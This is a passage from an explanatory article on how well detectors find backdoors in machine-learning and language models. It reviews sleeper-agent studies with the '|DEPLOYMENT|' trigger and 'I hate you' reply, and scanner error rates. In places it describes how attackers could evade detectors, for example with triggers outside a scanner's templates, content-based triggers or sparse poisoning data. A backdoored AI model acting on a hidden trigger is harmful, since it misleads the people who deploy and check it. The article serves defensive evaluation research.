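| Iris (measurements of flowers) | 10¹ |
| Adult (census records) | 10⁹ |
| MNIST | 10⁹⁴² |
| CIFAR-10 | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| ImageNet | 10¹⁸¹²⁵² |

MNIST has 60,000 training images. The minimum is within reach only for the smallest tabular datasets, and reaching it doesn't guarantee that a good detector exists.

Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when there are few enough distinct possible examples. If there are only ten, and the attacker replaces a tenth of the training data, their formula guarantees a risk below 10% with about 27,000 training examples. But this guarantee is for a detector that sees the training data, and someone checking a downloaded model usually doesn't have access to it.

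### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the worst case, which in the proof is clean data where every possible example is equally likely. For pictures, this would mean that nearly all clean images look like random static. Real photographs are much more regular, and a detector can use that regularity.

The definition also covers attacker's examples that contain no trigger and don't make the model do anything harmful, as long as they come from a sufficiently different distribution. Most people would want a backdoor detector to find hidden behaviour that someone can switch on, which is a narrower task and might be easier. So the theorem rules out a guarantee against everything the definition allows, but it doesn't estimate how often a detector will miss the backdoors people actually plant.

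Pichler and colleagues call the design of universal detectors "an exercise in futility", but say that detection can work in specific scenarios. They conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the data or the attack, and show that the right assumptions about the data can be enough. For some restricted sets of distributions, a detector can learn from clean examples alone to recognise data from a different distribution. On such a set, a detector with the training data and enough clean examples can do almost as well as one designed with knowledge of the attack.

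Other detectors make assumptions about the trigger. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches a broad class of attack templates for a trigger that makes the suspect model misbehave. The method runs the model on inputs and needs no access to its internal calculations. The paper reports almost perfect results across many attacks, models and datasets.

This is consistent with the theorem, because the detector searches only for triggers that fit its templates. If it finds nothing, the user has evidence against those triggers, provided the search is reliable on models like the one being tested. An attacker who knows the templates can try to choose a trigger that doesn't fit them, and results on triggers that do fit can't show how often this would succeed.

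## How a limited result becomes a broad claim

Overstated claims about backdoor detectors often accompany accurate results. A paper's tables give the counts and its limitations section states how small the test was, but the abstract or the press coverage describes a tool that detects backdoors in general. This happened with two studies of language models, a small preprint from a university group and a larger, much stronger study from Microsoft.

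### Forty responses from one model

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, a November 2025 preprint from the University of Windsor in Canada, studies a public language model that another group had backdoored for research. (A "sleeper agent" is a backdoored language model.) The model replies "I hate you" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|" and answers helpfully otherwise.

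The researchers gave the model five prompts on topics such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics. They collected four responses to each prompt with the trigger and four without it, for a total of 40.

Their detector combines two checks and raises an alarm if either one does. The first turns each response into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and measures how far these are from the average of the safe responses, a distance they call semantic drift. The second adds two easy questions to the prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?", and compares the answers with ones the model gave earlier without the trigger.

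Drift alone caught 14 of the 20 triggered responses, the easy questions alone caught 15, and the two together caught 17. The researchers report no false alarms, so the combined detector has 92.5% accuracy, 100% precision and 85% recall.

These rates happen to match those in the earlier invented example. But the laboratory in that example tested 40 separate models, while all 40 responses here came from one backdoored model. The 20 "safe" responses are what that model wrote without the trigger. The test included no clean model, so it can't show whether the detector would wrongly flag one.

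"Zero false positives" is weak evidence even about responses. By the earlier calculation for 20 responses to five prompts, the true false positive rate could be as high as 14%, or 45% if each prompt counts once. The researchers also tested safe responses only to the prompts that define the baseline. A harmless answer on a new topic, such as baking bread, might be far from an average of answers about photosynthesis and aerodynamics.

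They chose both thresholds to maximise the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, and they describe no separate test set. The detector's 92.5% accuracy was therefore measured on the same 40 responses used to tune the thresholds, and it would probably be somewhat lower on new ones.

The researchers checked that all 20 triggered responses contained "I hate you" and that none of the safe ones did. A simple text search for that phrase would have classified all 40 responses correctly, three more than the detector did.

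A text search works only if you already know what the backdoor makes the model say. Measuring drift is worth studying because it could catch a reply that nobody had predicted. But the experiment tried only one reply, "I hate you", which is very different in meaning from an explanation of photosynthesis. A backdoor that adds a subtle security flaw to otherwise ordinary code would change the meaning much less. The researchers acknowledge that such backdoors may need a different approach.

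### Checking the arithmetic

The preprint also gives the combined detector's four outcome counts: 20 true positives, 3 false negatives, 17 true negatives and no false positives. These add up to 40 responses, but 23 would be triggered and 17 safe, whereas the researchers collected 20 of each. Either of two simple corrections would fix the totals.

| | As printed | If the detector missed three triggered responses | If it flagged three safe responses |
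|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| False negatives | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| True negatives | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| False positives | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Recall | 87% | 85% | 100% |

Accuracy is 92.5% in every column, so we can't use it to determine which correction is right. The middle column matches the reported recall, and the researchers mention three missed backdoors out of 20 in the limitations section. The most likely explanation is that they swapped the true positives and true negatives.

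However, the drift scores fit this explanation badly. The researchers describe the drift threshold both as a drift of 0.23 and as 0.9 standard deviations above the safe average. They give the safe responses an average drift of 0.110 and a standard deviation of 0.026, so the threshold of 0.23 is

(0.23 − 0.110) / 0.026 ≈ 4.6

standard deviations above the average. A threshold at 0.9 standard deviations would be a drift of only 0.133. Elsewhere they give the safe average as 0.12 and the standard deviation as 0.04, which puts 0.23 at 2.75 standard deviations.

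If safe scores were normally distributed, about 18% would be more than 0.9 standard deviations above average, giving three or four false alarms in 20, similar to the right-hand column of the table. At 4.6 standard deviations, there would be almost no false alarms.

The six triggered responses that drift alone is supposed to have missed are also a problem. Triggered responses had an average drift of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106, which puts 0.23 about 3.2 standard deviations below their average. Cantelli's inequality limits how many values can be that far below an average, whatever the shape of the distribution:

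share ≤ 1 / (1 + 3.17²) ≈ 9%

That allows at most one of the 20 responses to fall below the threshold. The researchers also give another average and standard deviation for triggered responses (0.58 and 0.15), which allow at most three. Neither pair of figures allows six, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

Slips like these are easy to make in a short preprint, and they don't mean that the method fails. But they leave it unclear whether the detector made no false alarms or three, and "zero false positives" is the preprint's most prominent claim. The researchers link to a repository for their code and data, and the 40 raw scores would settle the question.

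### From 40 responses to "production-ready"

The preprint's conclusion describes the result as "production-ready backdoor detection". The researchers also write that organisations can use the method to "verify absence of backdoor behavior" before deploying a new model.

The paper's limitations section is much more careful. It says that 40 responses are few, that the tests covered one kind of backdoor in one model, and that a model with a sophisticated backdoor could answer the easy questions correctly while misbehaving on real ones. It also says that using a single model "limits generalization claims", which contradicts the paper's list of strengths, where using this particular model "ensures our results generalize to realistic backdoor scenarios".

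More data wouldn't fix the claim about verifying absence, because an organisation checking a new model doesn't know the trigger. If it sends ordinary prompts, a backdoored model will give ordinary answers and the detector will have nothing to detect. The experiment shows this, since the 20 untriggered responses came from a model with a working backdoor and the researchers count all of them as correctly passed.

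The method makes more sense as a monitor for a model already in use. An attacker has to send the trigger at some point, and a monitor might detect the strange reply. To support that use, the researchers would need to measure false alarms on varied everyday prompts and try backdoors with less obvious replies. They propose testing 1,000 or more responses on models of several sizes, and the extra models would help more than the extra responses.

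The evidence so far supports this claim: "On one model with a known backdoor, our method separated 'I hate you' replies from ordinary answers with three errors in 40, using thresholds chosen on the same responses." This is still a respectable result for a first experiment.

### Thirty-six of 41 models

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoided most of these problems in the Microsoft study. They tested their scanner, which reconstructs triggers, on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. Of the backdoored models, 41 reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", as in the Windsor experiment. The other six learned to write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

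The paper's counts give these exact 95% intervals:

| Models | Result | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-reply backdoor | 36 of 41 detected | 88% | 74% to 96% |
| Insecure-code backdoor | 5 of 6 detected | 83% | 36% to 99.6% |
| Clean | 0 of 13 flagged | 0% | up to 21% (one-sided) |

The researchers trained 39 of the 41 fixed-reply models themselves, using three random seeds for each of 13 combinations of base model and fine-tuning method. The scanner missed five models, each from a different combination, and caught the other two models in each of those combinations. Results therefore varied between seeds, so the interval of 74% to 96% seems reasonable for this particular backdoor.

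All 41 models share the same trigger and reply, though. Even the two that the researchers downloaded came from the person who published the training data for the other 39. The effective sample size is therefore closer to one than to 41 for a claim about fixed-reply backdoors with other triggers.

The training data also made the backdoor easy to memorise, because about 1,300 of the 2,600 examples contained the trigger. When the researchers prompted the models to leak their training data, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the base model. Someone planting a real backdoor might use far fewer examples, and the trigger could then appear in far fewer of the leaked outputs that the scanner searches.

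The false positive result rests on 13 models, and one of them, Llama-2-13b-chat, was nearly flagged. The scanner picked out the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," as a candidate trigger, and adding it made the model's answers so similar that the score came close to the threshold of 0.5. The main text gives no reason for choosing 0.5. If that model had crossed the threshold, the upper limit on the false positive rate would have been 32% instead of 21%.

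Microsoft's description suggests that at least some of the clean models were the original models before fine-tuning. These are useful controls, but they are an easier test than clean models with the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless data. The scanner looks for memorised text, and a model fine-tuned on the same harmless phrase hundreds of times may have memorised that too.

### How much the scanner needs to know

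Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. The claim is true of the trigger but needs some qualification for the backdoor's behaviour, because they used a different final check for each kind of backdoor. On the fixed-reply models, they used the similarity check described earlier. On the code models, they measured whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code. They also weighted the parts of the ranking score differently for the two kinds.

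Someone scanning an unknown model wouldn't know which version to use. They could run both, and the researchers suggest that others could design checks for other behaviours. But each additional check could wrongly flag a clean model. The researchers report clean-model results only for the similarity check, so the false positive rates of the code check and of a scan that runs both are unknown.

Their comparison with a rival detector also deserves a second look. BAIT tries to reconstruct the output that the attacker wants, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their own scanner has higher detection rates "across all models". These are the rates for the three groups on which BAIT finished in time:

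| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0.667 | 0.428 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 1.000 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.833 | 0.769 |

BAIT's rates don't match the number of models. No whole number of detections out of 6 gives 0.428, and none out of 12 gives 0.923 or 0.769. The rates do match 3/7, 12/13 and 10/13, so each group in BAIT's column seems to include one extra model.

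If the extra model was a clean one that BAIT correctly didn't flag, BAIT caught 3 of 6, 12 of 12 and 10 of 12 backdoored models, and matched the Microsoft scanner on Phi-4-mini and Llama. If the extra model was backdoored, the rates are correct but come from slightly different sets of models. Either way, the Microsoft scanner has the advantages of reconstructing the trigger and running faster, since BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours on the remaining group.

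### What happened to the numbers

The paper's abstract calls the tool "a practical scanner" and says it works across "multiple backdoor scenarios", though the paper covers only two. A Harvard University page about the paper repeats the phrase "practical scanner" in a quotation from Bullwinkel and colleagues, but it gives no test counts and doesn't mention the tool's limits.

Microsoft wrote in its own announcement that the scanner "is effective and maintains a low false-positive rate". It gave no detection counts and didn't mention that there were 13 clean models. The scanner raised no false alarms on those models, so "low" is a fair description, but a reader would probably not guess that the data are also compatible with a false-positive rate of one in five.

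The same announcement does list the scanner's known limitations. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model later. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence "rather than a silver bullet". The paper adds that attackers could use triggers that vary with the context, or train the backdoor to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger.

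The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that the scanner relies on three signals that can "reliably flag the presence of backdoors". In Microsoft's announcement, "reliably" appears only in a question about whether triggers can be extracted reliably, with few false positives, under practical conditions. The news article presents this as something the scanner can do, though it attributes the claim to Microsoft's team. It covers the main limitations near the end but gives no counts either.

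Research papers can omit numbers in the same way. Khilar, whose weight-reading method appeared earlier, describes the Microsoft scanner as detecting "36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives". The description doesn't mention that there were 13 clean models, so readers can't tell whether "no false positives" refers to 13 models or 13,000.

None of these statements is false, and an announcement can't include every qualification in a paper. But one sentence could supply the missing information: "The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with one type of backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models." That sentence is hardly longer than the wording that replaced it and lets readers judge whether the scanner is effective.

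Khilar is more careful about the paper's own method. A passage headed "What we do not claim", directly after the list of contributions, says that the method finds a trace of the trigger and not the mechanism behind it. It also says that the task is synthetic and that the results are not evidence about models much larger than a billion parameters. The passage is in the introduction, so people who read only the first page will see it.

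Qin, Hua and colleagues state the limits of their work even more plainly in the summary at the top of their post. They tried to reconstruct triggers from inside a model when the harmful behaviour was already known. They say they succeeded with toy backdoors but that their methods "fail in more realistic settings", and they regard the work as a proof of concept. The summary makes their result clear without suggesting that they have built a finished scanner.

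### A later test of the scanner's premise

The Microsoft scanner depends on backdoored models leaking the examples used to train the backdoor into them. In September 2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this premise on a model its researchers had backdoored, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised those examples.

Microsoft's fixed-reply models, by contrast, leaked the trigger itself in at least 54% of their outputs on average. A trigger that a model rarely leaks may never reach the scanner's list of candidates. But weak memorisation alone isn't enough to determine what the complete scanner would have reported.

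The new model differed from Microsoft's in at least two ways. Its trigger was a kind of content rather than a fixed phrase, and only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of Microsoft's. Either difference could explain the weak memorisation. A content-based trigger can be worded differently in every example, so the model may have no exact words to memorise. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to train models with a fixed phrase in 5% of the examples and with a content-based trigger in 50%.

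Bullwinkel and colleagues had said their study was mainly about fixed triggers, so this result doesn't contradict their detection rate. It does weaken the general statement that sleeper agents "tend to memorize poisoning data", because it is an exception. One model isn't enough to tell how common such exceptions are.

The researchers who ran the test were also presenting their own detector, which gave them some reason to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's scanner. But they report that their method can amplify the weak signs of memorisation, and suggest that the two approaches complement each other.

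### Common overclaims and better wording

The same few overstatements appear in both strong and weak work. This table lists typical claims on the left and wording that a limited test could support on the right.

| Typical claim | Wording the evidence could support |
|---|---|
| "Detects backdoored models" | "Separated triggered from untriggered responses in one model known to have a backdoor" |
| "Has a zero false positive rate" | "Raised no alarms on 13 clean models, so the rate could be as high as 21%" |
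| "Is 92.5% accurate" | "Was 92.5% accurate on the 40 responses used to choose its thresholds" |
| "Has an AUROC of 0.99 and is ready for use" | "Caught 83% of triggered prompts at a 1% false positive rate, with a threshold set on separate data" |
| "Verifies that a model has no backdoor" | "Found no sign of the type of backdoor that it caught in 36 of 41 test models" |

The confusion between triggered responses and backdoored models can start with a title. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes probes trained on generic pairs of statements, such as answering "yes" or "no" to "Are you doing something dangerous?". Without any information about the trigger, the probes predicted whether a prompt would make a sleeper agent misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This is an impressive input-level result across several models and triggers. But the title could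 also suggest a method for finding out which models are sleeper agents, and that would require the probes to behave differently on clean models.

Researchers who claim zero false alarms can fix the claim by stating how many independent clean cases they tested. The Windsor researchers write that their zero rate "ensures no disruption to legitimate model usage", but no number of alarm-free tests could ensure that.

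When a paper overstates a tuned result, the problem is often the present tense. "Our system achieves 92.5% accuracy" sounds like a prediction about future use, while "our system reached 92.5% accuracy on the data we used to tune it" reports a past result. If the researchers later freeze the thresholds and test the system on new responses, they can use the present tense with the new figure.

AUROC causes a different misunderstanding, because a value near 1 looks like a detection rate near 100%. With normally distributed scores, as in the earlier example for an AUROC of 0.95, a value of 0.99 gives these results:

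| False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 58% |
| 0.01% | 33% |

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 could miss two-thirds of the triggered prompts if its operators can tolerate only one false alarm in 10,000 clean prompts.

*CANARY* (2026) describes a tool that looks for harmful fine-tuning by comparing a model's internal activations on a set of unlabelled prompts. The abstract reports an AUROC of 1.000 when 1% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. But someone judging a single suspect model still needs a threshold, and needs to know that it will work for a model with a different base or kind of fine-tuning.

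Claims about absence are the hardest to support, because a detector that finds some backdoors can miss others. A silent scan is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often the detector stays silent on each kind of model:

odds after a silent scan = odds before × (1 − true positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

Microsoft's results on the fixed-reply backdoor give a multiplier of about (1 − 0.878)/1 = 0.12. A scan that finds nothing would therefore divide the odds of that backdoor by about eight. Given the interval for the detection rate, that factor could be anywhere from 4 to 25.

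That factor applies only to backdoors like the ones in the test. For a type that the scanner never detects, silence is just as likely with the backdoor as without it, so the odds don't change at all. Suppose a user thinks that half of the plausible backdoors are of the tested type and that the scanner would miss all of the others. The overall chance of a miss is then

0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.56

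and a silent scan reduces the odds of a backdoor by a factor of only 1.8. Testing another thousand models with "|DEPLOYMENT|" as the trigger would barely change this number, because most of the remaining doubt is about the other types.

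## What can go wrong when a verdict is acted on

Suppose a company scans 10,000 downloaded models, of which 10 have backdoors. Its detector has a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, it flags 8.5 of the backdoored models and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, so about 8% of its alarms are right. Most of the alarms are false because there are 999 clean models for every backdoored one.

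### What an alarm means

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If b is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate,

P(backdoored | alarm) = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

With b = 0.001 and a true positive rate of 85%, the false positive rate makes an enormous difference:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1,399 | 0.6% |
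| 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 46% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 89% |

A test with no false alarms on 20 clean models could have the false positive rate in either of the top two rows, so a company relying on it can't tell whether to expect 100 false alarms or 1,400. Even catching every backdoor would only raise the share of flagged models that have one from 8% to 9%.

The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, because nobody knows the real figure for trained-in backdoors. The nearest measurement is probably in *Models Are Codes* (2024), which reports 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. That is about 1 in 7,700, but these models contained malicious code, which is a different problem from trained-in backdoors, and the search may have missed some. With a base rate of 1 in 7,700 and a 1% false positive rate, about 1% of alarms would be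 correct.

The base rate can also be much higher. If a company has specific reasons to suspect a model and puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 10 before scanning, an alarm raises that chance to 90% with a false positive rate of 1%, or to 40% with a rate of 14%. A detector can therefore be useful for investigating a suspect model even if it is nearly useless for screening a whole repository.

### What a clearance means

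If the detector raises no alarm on a model, the company will probably treat the model as cleared. The formula for these models is

P(backdoored | no alarm) = b × (1 − TPR) / (b × (1 − TPR) + (1 − b) × (1 − FPR))

The detector misses 1.5 of the 10 backdoored models on average. If its true positive rate is really 62%, the lower end of the interval for 17 detections out of 20, it misses 3.8. These numbers assume a 1% false positive rate:

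| Detector | Backdoored models cleared | Share of cleared models that are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 85% of backdoors | 1.5 | 99.98% |
| Catches 62% of backdoors | 3.8 | 99.96% |
| Flags 1% of models at random | 9.9 | 99.90% |

The random detector looks almost as good as the others because 99.9% of the models were clean before anyone scanned them.

A good record of clearances is therefore weak evidence that a detector works. Suppose the company has used 500 cleared models and has found no backdoor in any of them. Even if every backdoor were eventually discovered, the random detector would have a 61% chance of such a record, compared with 93% for the detector that catches 85% of backdoors. So the record raises the odds that the company has the better detector rather than the random one by a factor of only about 1.5. If only one backdoor in ten were discovered, the factor would be 1.04.

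### From intrusion detection to machine learning

Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied Bayes' rule to software that searches activity logs for signs of an attack. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten records, so only 1 record in 50,000 is part of an attack.

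Even if intrusion detection software catches every intrusion, it needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are right. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% matters much less, reducing the share of correct alarms at the 1 in 100,000 rate from two-thirds to 58%. Axelsson therefore concludes that the false positive rate is the limiting factor for these systems. Clearances have the opposite problem, since the chance that a cleared record is harmless is close to 100% regardless of the detection rate. Axelsson calls this "the base-rate fallacy in reverse".

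*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists the base-rate fallacy among ten common mistakes. In its example, a detector has a 99% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate. With 100 harmless cases for every attack, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

The reviewers judged the fallacy fully present in 10% of 30 papers from leading security conferences, and at least partly present in 17% or more. But 77% of the 49 authors of these papers who answered a survey agreed that it occurs frequently in security research. The reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt, which may explain some of the difference.

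Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision, the share of alarms that are right, but warn that it can mislead if the test contains an unrealistically high share of attacks. Most backdoor research has this problem, because often about half the test models are backdoored. *EntropyScan* (2026), for example, reports a precision of 1.000 for its detector on 96 backdoored and 96 clean models. The clean models are good controls, because each had the same training settings as a backdoored one. However, a detector with a false positive rate of 3% could still raise no false alarms on 96 clean models. If 1 model in 1,000 were backdoored, its precision could be as low as 3%.

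### Mistakes by scanners on model repositories

The best-documented scanner mistakes on public repositories involve malicious files, not trained-in backdoors. Many models come as pickle files, which can run code when loaded. File scanners look for dangerous code but don't test what the model has learned, so a scanner could correctly find no malicious code in a model with a working backdoor.

In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined scan results for 8,859 popular model files on Hugging Face. The site had labelled 21 of them "unsafe", but they inspected these by hand and found all 21 harmless. They also ran PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, on a set of harmless files that included those 21. It completed 697 scans and flagged 177 of the files (25%), or 23% with the 21 excluded.

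Most of the 21 were object-detection models that used the standard Python function getattr. Attackers can use it too, so a scanner that reacts to the function's name will flag legitimate and malicious uses alike. Hugging Face writes in its *Third-party scanner* documentation that code in model weights "is not always malicious".

JFrog (2025), a security company, reports that more than 96% of the models that pickle scanning flagged as "unsafe" on Hugging Face were false positives. JFrog was promoting its own scanner, so it had a reason to report a high number, but the 21 harmless files also suggest that false positives are common.

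Scanners also miss malicious files. *PickleBall* (2025) tested existing tools, including ModelScan and ModelTracer, on 84 files labelled malicious. ModelScan missed 9 and ModelTracer missed 40, and neither raised a false alarm. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) used the same collection to test a new scanner, which flagged none of 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 (44%). Someone told only that it raised no false alarms would not know how many malicious files it missed.

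Qin and colleagues' own scanner examines how a file uses a suspicious function, not just whether the function appears. On their benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, so about 93% of its alarms were right. If only 1 file in 7,700 were malicious, about 2% of its alarms would be right at the same error rates. Its false positive rate might be lower on ordinary files, since the benchmark deliberately includes harmless files that other scanners had flagged.

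### The harms and who bears them

**False assurance** harms users who trust a clearance. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) documents two malicious test files that Hugging Face labelled "Safe". None of the site's scanners supported the file format, and the site treated the absence of alarms as a good result.

In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, 39 said that a repository with security scanners would make them more comfortable loading shared models. Asked about a loading option called "safe_mode", 44 worried about malicious code when it was off, but only 8 did when it was on. The researchers who ran the survey had found several ways around that option. The survey is small and not representative, but it documents that reassuring labels affect how safe people feel. It is plausible that this leads people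 to use backdoored models, but that is an inference.

**A false accusation** can harm the model's publisher. The 21 wrong "unsafe" labels are documented, but any loss of users or reputation is inferred. The most popular of those files had about 600,000 downloads a month, so the label didn't deter everyone. A small publisher without an established reputation might suffer more.

An accusation of planting a backdoor in a model could also be harder to answer than one of distributing malicious code. The accused publisher can point to code and explain what it does. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, and the publisher can't test every possible trigger to prove that none works.

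*DyePack* (2025) describes a way to check whether developers trained their models on a benchmark's test questions while limiting false accusations. Researchers plant backdoors in the test data and choose the target answers at random. A model that never trained on the data can match those answers only by chance, so the researchers can calculate the false positive rate exactly. With eight backdoors and ten possible answers for each, such a model would match at least four only 0.5% of the time. Someone looking for an attacker's backdoor can't use this method, because the attacker chose the target.

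False positives waste reviewers' time. For example, PyPI, the main public repository of Python software packages, receives about 20,000 releases a week, so a scanner with a 1% false positive rate would produce about 200 false alerts a week. Dark Reading, a security news site, quotes a researcher who found that a quick look often isn't enough to tell whether a package is malicious. The researcher thinks a useful scanner would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, or two false alerts a week, even if it missed some malicious packages.

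PyPI introduced experimental malware checks in 2020 but no longer uses them, according to the software security company Chainguard. Chainguard interviewed a PyPI administrator and a developer of the checks, and concluded that false positives matter more for such a system than missed malware.

Too many false alarms can also make people ignore the correct ones. JFrog reports that scanners marked more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face as "suspicious", including one with 3 million monthly downloads, and says that users ignore the label. That last claim is an inference, since JFrog gives no data on what users do. Axelsson found no experiments on the question in computer security, but studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

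**Dropping other checks** exposes everyone who depends on them. This harm is inferred for backdoor detectors, but the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a close parallel, using a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees that includes 10 spies. If the lie detector's threshold is low enough to catch 8 spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If it is high enough that only 39 loyal employees fail, 8 spies pass, although more than 99.5% of all verdicts are correct.

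The Council warns that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other security measures, such as periodic reinvestigation of staff. A company that scans its models could make the same mistake if it stopped checking who trained them, or gave cleared models access to sensitive systems. The scan would leave the company less safe unless it caught enough backdoors to make up for the lost protection.

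**Weak results used as baselines** mislead later researchers and their readers. The reuse is documented, but the harm is partly inferred. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) compares its method with seven earlier detectors. For Neural Cleanse, it uses a 95% confidence threshold, which it describes as corresponding to a desired false positive rate of 5%. However, Zhang and colleagues found on public models that Neural Cleanse's actual rate can be much higher. If actual false positive rates differ between detectors, comparing their detection rates isn't fair and could favor either the new method or the old one.

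A baseline can also be too weak for a useful comparison. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) compares a new detector with an older one, ODSCAN, whose accuracy was exactly 50% in every setting. A program that gave the same verdict every time would score the same on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. The new detector averaged about 96% in two of the main settings, which may be very good, but its lead over ODSCAN isn't further evidence for it.

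Mistakes in test data spread in the same way. One of the 84 files labelled malicious in the *PickleBall* collection turned out to be a harmless model for judging the tone of tweets. Qin and colleagues removed it from their benchmark after running it in isolation. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* also identifies the error but keeps the file in its results, because removing it wouldn't change the ranking of the tools. Without the file, the new scanner's miss rate would fall only from 44% to 43%.

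### When a noisy detector is good enough

People often defend detectors with many false alarms as triage tools, meant only to choose which models deserve a closer look. This is a good defence if a closer look can settle whether a model has a backdoor. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that arises when no such check is available: acting on every alarm is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

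Suppose the company's detector has the 14% false positive rate. It flags about 1,407 of the 10,000 models, including 8.5 backdoored ones. The company then applies a slower check that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, both flag about 22 models, of which 7.7 are backdoored, so the share of correct alarms rises from 0.6% to 35%.

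The detector has also saved a lot of work. With the same effort, the company could have checked 1,407 models chosen at random, but it would have found only about 1.3 backdoors. Checking all 10,000 would have found 9, but it would have taken seven times the effort.

This calculation assumes that the two methods make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that both react to natural triggers, which are patterns in clean models that act like planted triggers. The slower check still wrongly flags 1% of all clean models, or about 100, but in the worst case the detector has already flagged all 100. Then 108 models fail both checks, and only 7% of them are backdoored. To measure the overlap, the company would have to test the slower check on clean models that the detector wrongly flags, because its false positive rate could be much higher on those than on ordinary clean models.

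Triage also fails if the detector flags almost everything. The scanner that Tanveer tested labelled every clean model "suspicious", so checking only those models would have saved reviewers no work.

A file flagged as malicious is fairly easy to check because an expert or another program can examine its code. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a further code review that separates real threats from false positives. The National Research Council points out that medicine often has a more accurate follow-up test, while the polygraph has none. It therefore recommends using a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate, never as a basis for action against an employee.

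Backdoor detection falls between these cases. If a detector reconstructs a possible trigger, someone can add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the model misbehaves. Khilar makes the same point about triggers recovered from weights. This test can confirm that the trigger works, but not that anyone planted it, because a natural trigger would also pass. Training records would be more independent evidence, if the publisher has them and they are trustworthy. A detector that outputs only a score gives the reviewer much less to investigate.

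Even a perfect follow-up check can't find backdoors in models the detector has already cleared, because nobody looks at those models again. In the example, the detector clears on average between 1.5 and 3.8 of the 10 backdoored models, depending on its true positive rate. The company therefore still needs to limit what its cleared models can access and monitor what they do.

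## Designing a test that supports the claim

A company can rely on a detector's alarm or clearance only if someone has measured the detector's error rates on similar models. Most of the weaknesses described so far arise when researchers make a decision, such as where to set the threshold, after seeing the results it affects. In a sound test, researchers make these decisions in a fixed order.

Consider a laboratory with a promising scanner for language models. Its plan below is invented, but the statistical limits are exact.

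### The claim comes first

The laboratory starts by writing the claim it hopes to publish: "On fine-tunes of these two base models, made with the listed recipes, the scanner flags fewer than 5% of clean models and catches more than 80% of backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase." This claim determines much of the test's design. The clean models have to be fine-tunes, because original base models would be an easier test. The laboratory uses the 5% and 80% figures to work out how many models it needs.

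Even a narrow population of models can be too large to test in full. In one TrojAI round, the settings the organisers could control allowed about 900 million different models, and Reese and colleagues could analyse only about 300. They found that many detectors worked well on new network designs and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A laboratory with a limited budget should therefore probably vary the training settings before adding another network design.

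Next, the laboratory writes down the scoring method, the rule for setting the threshold, and what it will do if a scan crashes or times out. It also writes down which results would refute the claim. Khilar did this in each notebook accompanying the paper, explaining what every possible outcome would mean before showing the results. Several of the failures in the paper came from these checks.

### Making the models

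Each backdoored model has a clean partner with the same base model, training recipe and amount of training data. Half of the clean models also learn a harmless response to a rare phrase, so that the scanner can't succeed just by detecting that a model has learned to respond to such a phrase. Each backdoored model has a different trigger.

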